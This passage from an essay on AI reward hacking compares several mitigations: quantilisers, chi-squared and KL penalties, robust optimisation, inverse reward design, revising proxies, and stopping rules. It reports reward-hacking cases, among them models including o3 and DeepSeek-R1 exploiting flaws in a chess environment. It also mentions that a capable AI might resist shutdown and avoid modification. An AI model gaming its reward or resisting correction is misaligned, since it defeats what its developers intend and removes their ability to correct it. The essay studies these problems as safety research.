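| 0.04 | 25 times | 12.5% | 0.363 |
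| 0.005 | 200 times | 100% | 0.100 |

At its best, the quantiliser beats keeping the highest-scoring of eight samples, which gave 0.680. But the bound only limits harm and does not guarantee any benefit. Proxy B, for example, overrates the common but worthless answer *a*, so a quantiliser using it always gives that answer when *q* is 0.5 or below.

The bound also gives little protection when ordinary behaviour is already risky, and it applies to only one choice at a time. If a system quantilises each of three steps separately with *q* = 0.1, a disastrous sequence of three steps can become 1,000 times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this problem but requires a good supply of ordinary plans for the task. A developer can easily sample 1,000 short answers from a language model and choose at random among the best 100. This is much harder for longer tasks, and according to a reply in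 the comments on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Many developers already keep a language model near its reference policy with a penalty on KL divergence. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask what a proxy must be like for this to work. An earlier definition, which treated a proxy as safe only if it was the true reward up to scaling, is too strict to be practical. They instead call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number *r* across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

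One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, faster traffic goes with shorter journeys. But cars trained only to increase average speed learn to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them never get on. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem can't be detected from the correlation in ordinary driving.

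Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is a change from the reference policy, and each *σ* is a standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, *χ*², measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. To calculate it, one divides how often the new policy takes each action in each situation by how often the reference policy does, averages this ratio over the new policy's behaviour and subtracts 1. The limit applies only if the new policy takes no action that the reference policy never takes in the same situation.

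Chi-squared divergence penalises a policy much more heavily than KL divergence does for making rare behaviour common. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a chi-squared divergence of 9. A policy that raises an action's frequency from one in a million to 20% also has a KL divergence of about 2.3, but its chi-squared divergence is about 40,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus a multiple of *χ*, the square root of this divergence. They also compare how often each situation arises, whereas the usual penalty compares only the choices made in each situation. In their blood-sugar simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step differs little in any single choice, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they may differ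 for a system that holds long conversations or uses tools.

The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better. Each penalty is shown at the strength that worked best. The pandemic simulation's proxy leaves out the political downsides of restrictions, and the glucose simulation's proxy favours saving money on insulin. The tomato robot's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

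| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | **−1.15** | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | **−11.17** | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | **−47.6** | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | **9.17** | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | **16.94** | not tested |

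Training on the proxy alone produced policies much worse than the reference policy on every task. In the traffic and glucose simulations, training with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, because the penalty kept the system near a mediocre reference policy and the best policy was far from it.

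The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker than the case for comparing situations as well as choices. For the language model, results with the two penalties differ by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone reached −10.24, better than the chi-squared figure in the table. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

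### Training for the worst reward that fits

Robust control prepares a controller for every error within a bound, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do something similar for rewards. They consider every true reward that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the system to do as well as possible on the worst of them. If *a* is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, the worst possible change in true reward is

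$$r\,a-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}$$

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the policy's chi-squared divergence is 1.44, the true reward must rise by at least 0.40 standard deviations, whereas the earlier bound guaranteed only 0.35. If the divergence is 4, the true reward could fall by 0.24 standard deviations.

The new formula gives a more accurate worst case, but like the old one, it is positive exactly when *a* is greater than √(1 − *r*²) times *χ*. It therefore doesn't prove any additional policies safe. This condition is close to Karwowski's stopping rule, because √(1 − *r*²) equals sin *θ* when *r* is the cosine of *θ*. Both tests compare the proxy gain with how far behaviour has moved, though they measure that distance differently.

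Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five tasks. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method and remained competitive on true reward. Both methods use a second neural network to estimate how far behaviour has moved. When Liu and colleagues trained that network for longer, Laidlaw's method gave better worst-case results too, so part of their own method's improvement may come from better estimation.

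They also scored fixed policies for traffic and the pandemic on 1,000 randomly weighted rewards at each of several correlation levels. Their method had the highest average score and the lowest variance across a wide range of these levels. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time and acceleration. It had the best worst-case performance when the list of features was right, but did less well when the true reward included features missing from the list. It also shows which feature weights would hurt a policy most, so a designer can see which parts of the proxy need improving.

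The main difficulty is choosing *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose. If the real correlation is lower than the assumed one, the true reward can be worse than the calculated worst case. The calculation also fails for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because nothing limits how bad the true reward could be. Liu and colleagues left runs with such behaviour out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often it occurred.

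### Treating the stated cost as evidence

Designers write a cost with particular situations in mind, so a system can use those situations to interpret it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. The system assumes that the designer chose a cost that produced good behaviour in the setting where they developed it. It then asks which true costs would make that choice likely:

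$$P(c \mid \tilde c, M) \;\propto\; P(c)\;P(\tilde c \mid c, M)$$

Here *c̃* is the cost the designer wrote, *M* is the setting they wrote it for, and *c* is a possible true cost. *P*(*c*) is how likely *c* seemed beforehand. The last factor is the chance that a designer with true cost *c* would write *c̃*, which is higher when *c̃* leads to behaviour in *M* that has a low cost under *c*.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a yard and writes a cost that counts distance but ignores ice. Later the robot must choose between a detour that costs 8 and a short cut across ice that costs 4. If ice is dangerous, crossing it adds 10 to the true cost, and the robot initially assigns this a probability of one half. For simplicity, suppose the designer could have written only two costs, one that ignores ice and one that adds 10 for crossing it. The designer writes each with probability proportional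 to *e*^−*C*, where *C* is the true cost of the behaviour it produces in the yard.

| Test yard | Chance that ice is dangerous | Expected cost of the short cut | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ice | 50% | 9 | Detour |
| Same choice of routes, with ice | 0.25% | 4.03 | Short cut |

In a yard without ice, a cost that penalises ice and one that doesn't produce the same behaviour, so the robot can't infer the designer's view of ice from a missing penalty. In a yard with an icy short cut, a designer who thought ice was dangerous would almost certainly have added a penalty, so its absence is evidence that the designer didn't think so. The robot can therefore draw different conclusions from the same written cost, depending on where the designer tested it.

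If the robot's assumptions are right, it makes the best choice on average given what it knows. Unlike a robot that must stay close to its old behaviour, it can do new things when the written cost gives good evidence that they are safe. The robot needs a record of the test setting, a list of features that might matter and a realistic model of how designers choose costs.

All of these assumptions can be wrong. A robot can't be uncertain about ice if ice isn't on its list. A cost copied from another project, or written by a designer who never watched the robot in the yard, is much weaker evidence than the model assumes. If many features are untested, the robot may also find a possible risk on every route. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out what behaviour each possible cost would have produced.

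### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model shows how a proxy can harm whatever it omits, also propose a way to revise it. They define the sensitivity of a feature *i* as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

where *s_i* is the level of the feature, *U* is the true value of a state and *C* measures the resources it uses. Sensitivity is roughly how much value the next unit of resources would add if the machine spent it on that feature.

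In their recommendation example, the resources a feature uses grow with its square, so the scarcest feature is the most sensitive. If revenue and engagement quality start at 2, and diversity and well-being at 6, the first two are the right features to put in the proxy. But optimising them indefinitely eventually lowers the total, because they stay in the proxy after the other two have become more sensitive.

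Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first rule is to keep the proxy focused on the most sensitive features and update it regularly. Each small step then improves the true outcome, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. The guarantee ends when the least sensitive features in the proxy become as sensitive as the most sensitive ones left out.

Their second rule puts the most and least sensitive features in the proxy and makes the machine hold all the others constant. Under their model's assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. The table shows what happens if the machine fully optimises each pair before the designer changes it.

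| Pair optimised | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16.00 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Quality and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and quality | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **20.00** |

Neth objects that the designer needed a proxy because some measurements were missing, and the rule requires those same measurements. The designer has to measure every feature at some point and know how much each one contributes to true value. It is also difficult to hold the other features constant, because nobody can check that an unmeasured feature has stayed the same.

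This objection is decisive for features that nobody can measure, but weaker when measurement is just slow or expensive, which is a common reason for using a proxy. A recommendation company can't survey every user about every post, but an annual survey might show that well-being has become scarce compared with revenue. That could be enough to decide which features to add to the proxy, although choosing their weights would take more information.

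Using several proxies at once may help, but Neth points out that they can all fail to measure the same feature. Liu and colleagues found in their language-model experiment that combining several reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a weaker rule that needs less information. People start with the best proxy they can find and watch whether the outcome is getting better or worse overall, without having to say by how much. If it gets worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. This prevents a long decline, provided people notice the outcome getting worse and can stop the system. It doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because the first step might already do harm.

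People may notice a decline too late. In the happiness example that starts from 3 of each, if they notice only when happiness reaches 4.2, their total is already well below where it started. Such delays are common when harm builds up slowly. Karwowski's rule avoids the problem by stopping before any fall, but it requires a bound on the proxy's error.

Neth adds that a fall in the outcome may have nothing to do with the proxy, for example if a natural disaster caused it or opponents are undoing the system's good work. A company can often separate these causes by keeping the old system for a random group of users and comparing the two groups. A government that changes a national policy for everyone cannot make this comparison. Neth also warns that institutions may have legal reasons to keep optimising, and that a capable AI system might resist being switched off.

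### Should there be a limit on optimising general-purpose systems?

Maier and colleagues think that waiting for signs of trouble is too risky for general-purpose AI systems. They point to a gap between a trained system and its objective, and a second gap between the objective and what developers want, which arises because people's preferences are vague and often inconsistent. They use El-Mhamdi's work with Hoang and Majka to argue that strong optimisation can turn such gaps into serious harm. According to their summary, a proxy stays useful when extreme errors are rarer than extremely good outcomes. They consider this unlikely for a general-purpose system, because its behaviour can go wrong in many ways that the proxy doesn't measure.

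Many different goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gains resources and avoids modification. Maier and colleagues therefore expect optimisation to favour these behaviours and eventually to produce systems that people can't correct. As an early sign of the broader problem, they cite experiments in which models including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a strong chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess environment instead. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, they conclude that developers need to limit it in a principled way, either by stopping training early or by restricting a model's capacity.

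The mathematical results do not support the claim that harm is the default. Selecting by a proxy does worse than choosing at random only if the proxy's errors depend on the outcome, as when the worst candidates have the largest errors. That could well be true of a system that deceives its evaluators, but Maier and colleagues would have to show that it is true of general-purpose systems as a class, because not knowing how the errors are distributed is no evidence that they follow the most harmful pattern.

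Whether optimising harder keeps helping depends less on the number of sources of error than on whether any of them is extreme. The sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, in which case optimising harder keeps helping. But a single source of very large errors could still dominate the highest scores.

The experiments are also mixed. In Karwowski's simulations, true reward did not fall in more than four-fifths of cases, though the simulated worlds were tiny and their rewards were random. Studies of language models found that quality, as scored by another model, rose and then fell. But developers can look for such a peak during training by collecting new human judgements, so they don't need to know in advance where it is.

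A single limit on optimisation for all systems would also be hard to justify, because the safe amount depends on the proxy. For Wahi's proxy B, even keeping the better of two samples makes the outcome worse, while a proxy with normally distributed errors may never cause harm, however much it is optimised. Maier and colleagues do not say how to calculate the limit, and unless the breaking point can be located, nobody can be sure that a given limit is safely below it.

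Their argument is strongest for harm that people can't reverse, because they then can't find the peak by passing it. A developer in that position could use a quantiliser's bound, which doesn't depend on knowing where the peak is. But if ordinary behaviour carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, setting *q* = 0.1 allows a chance of up to one in 100,000 each time the system chooses a plan. At that level of risk, the chance of at least one disaster in 100,000 independent choices would be about 63%.
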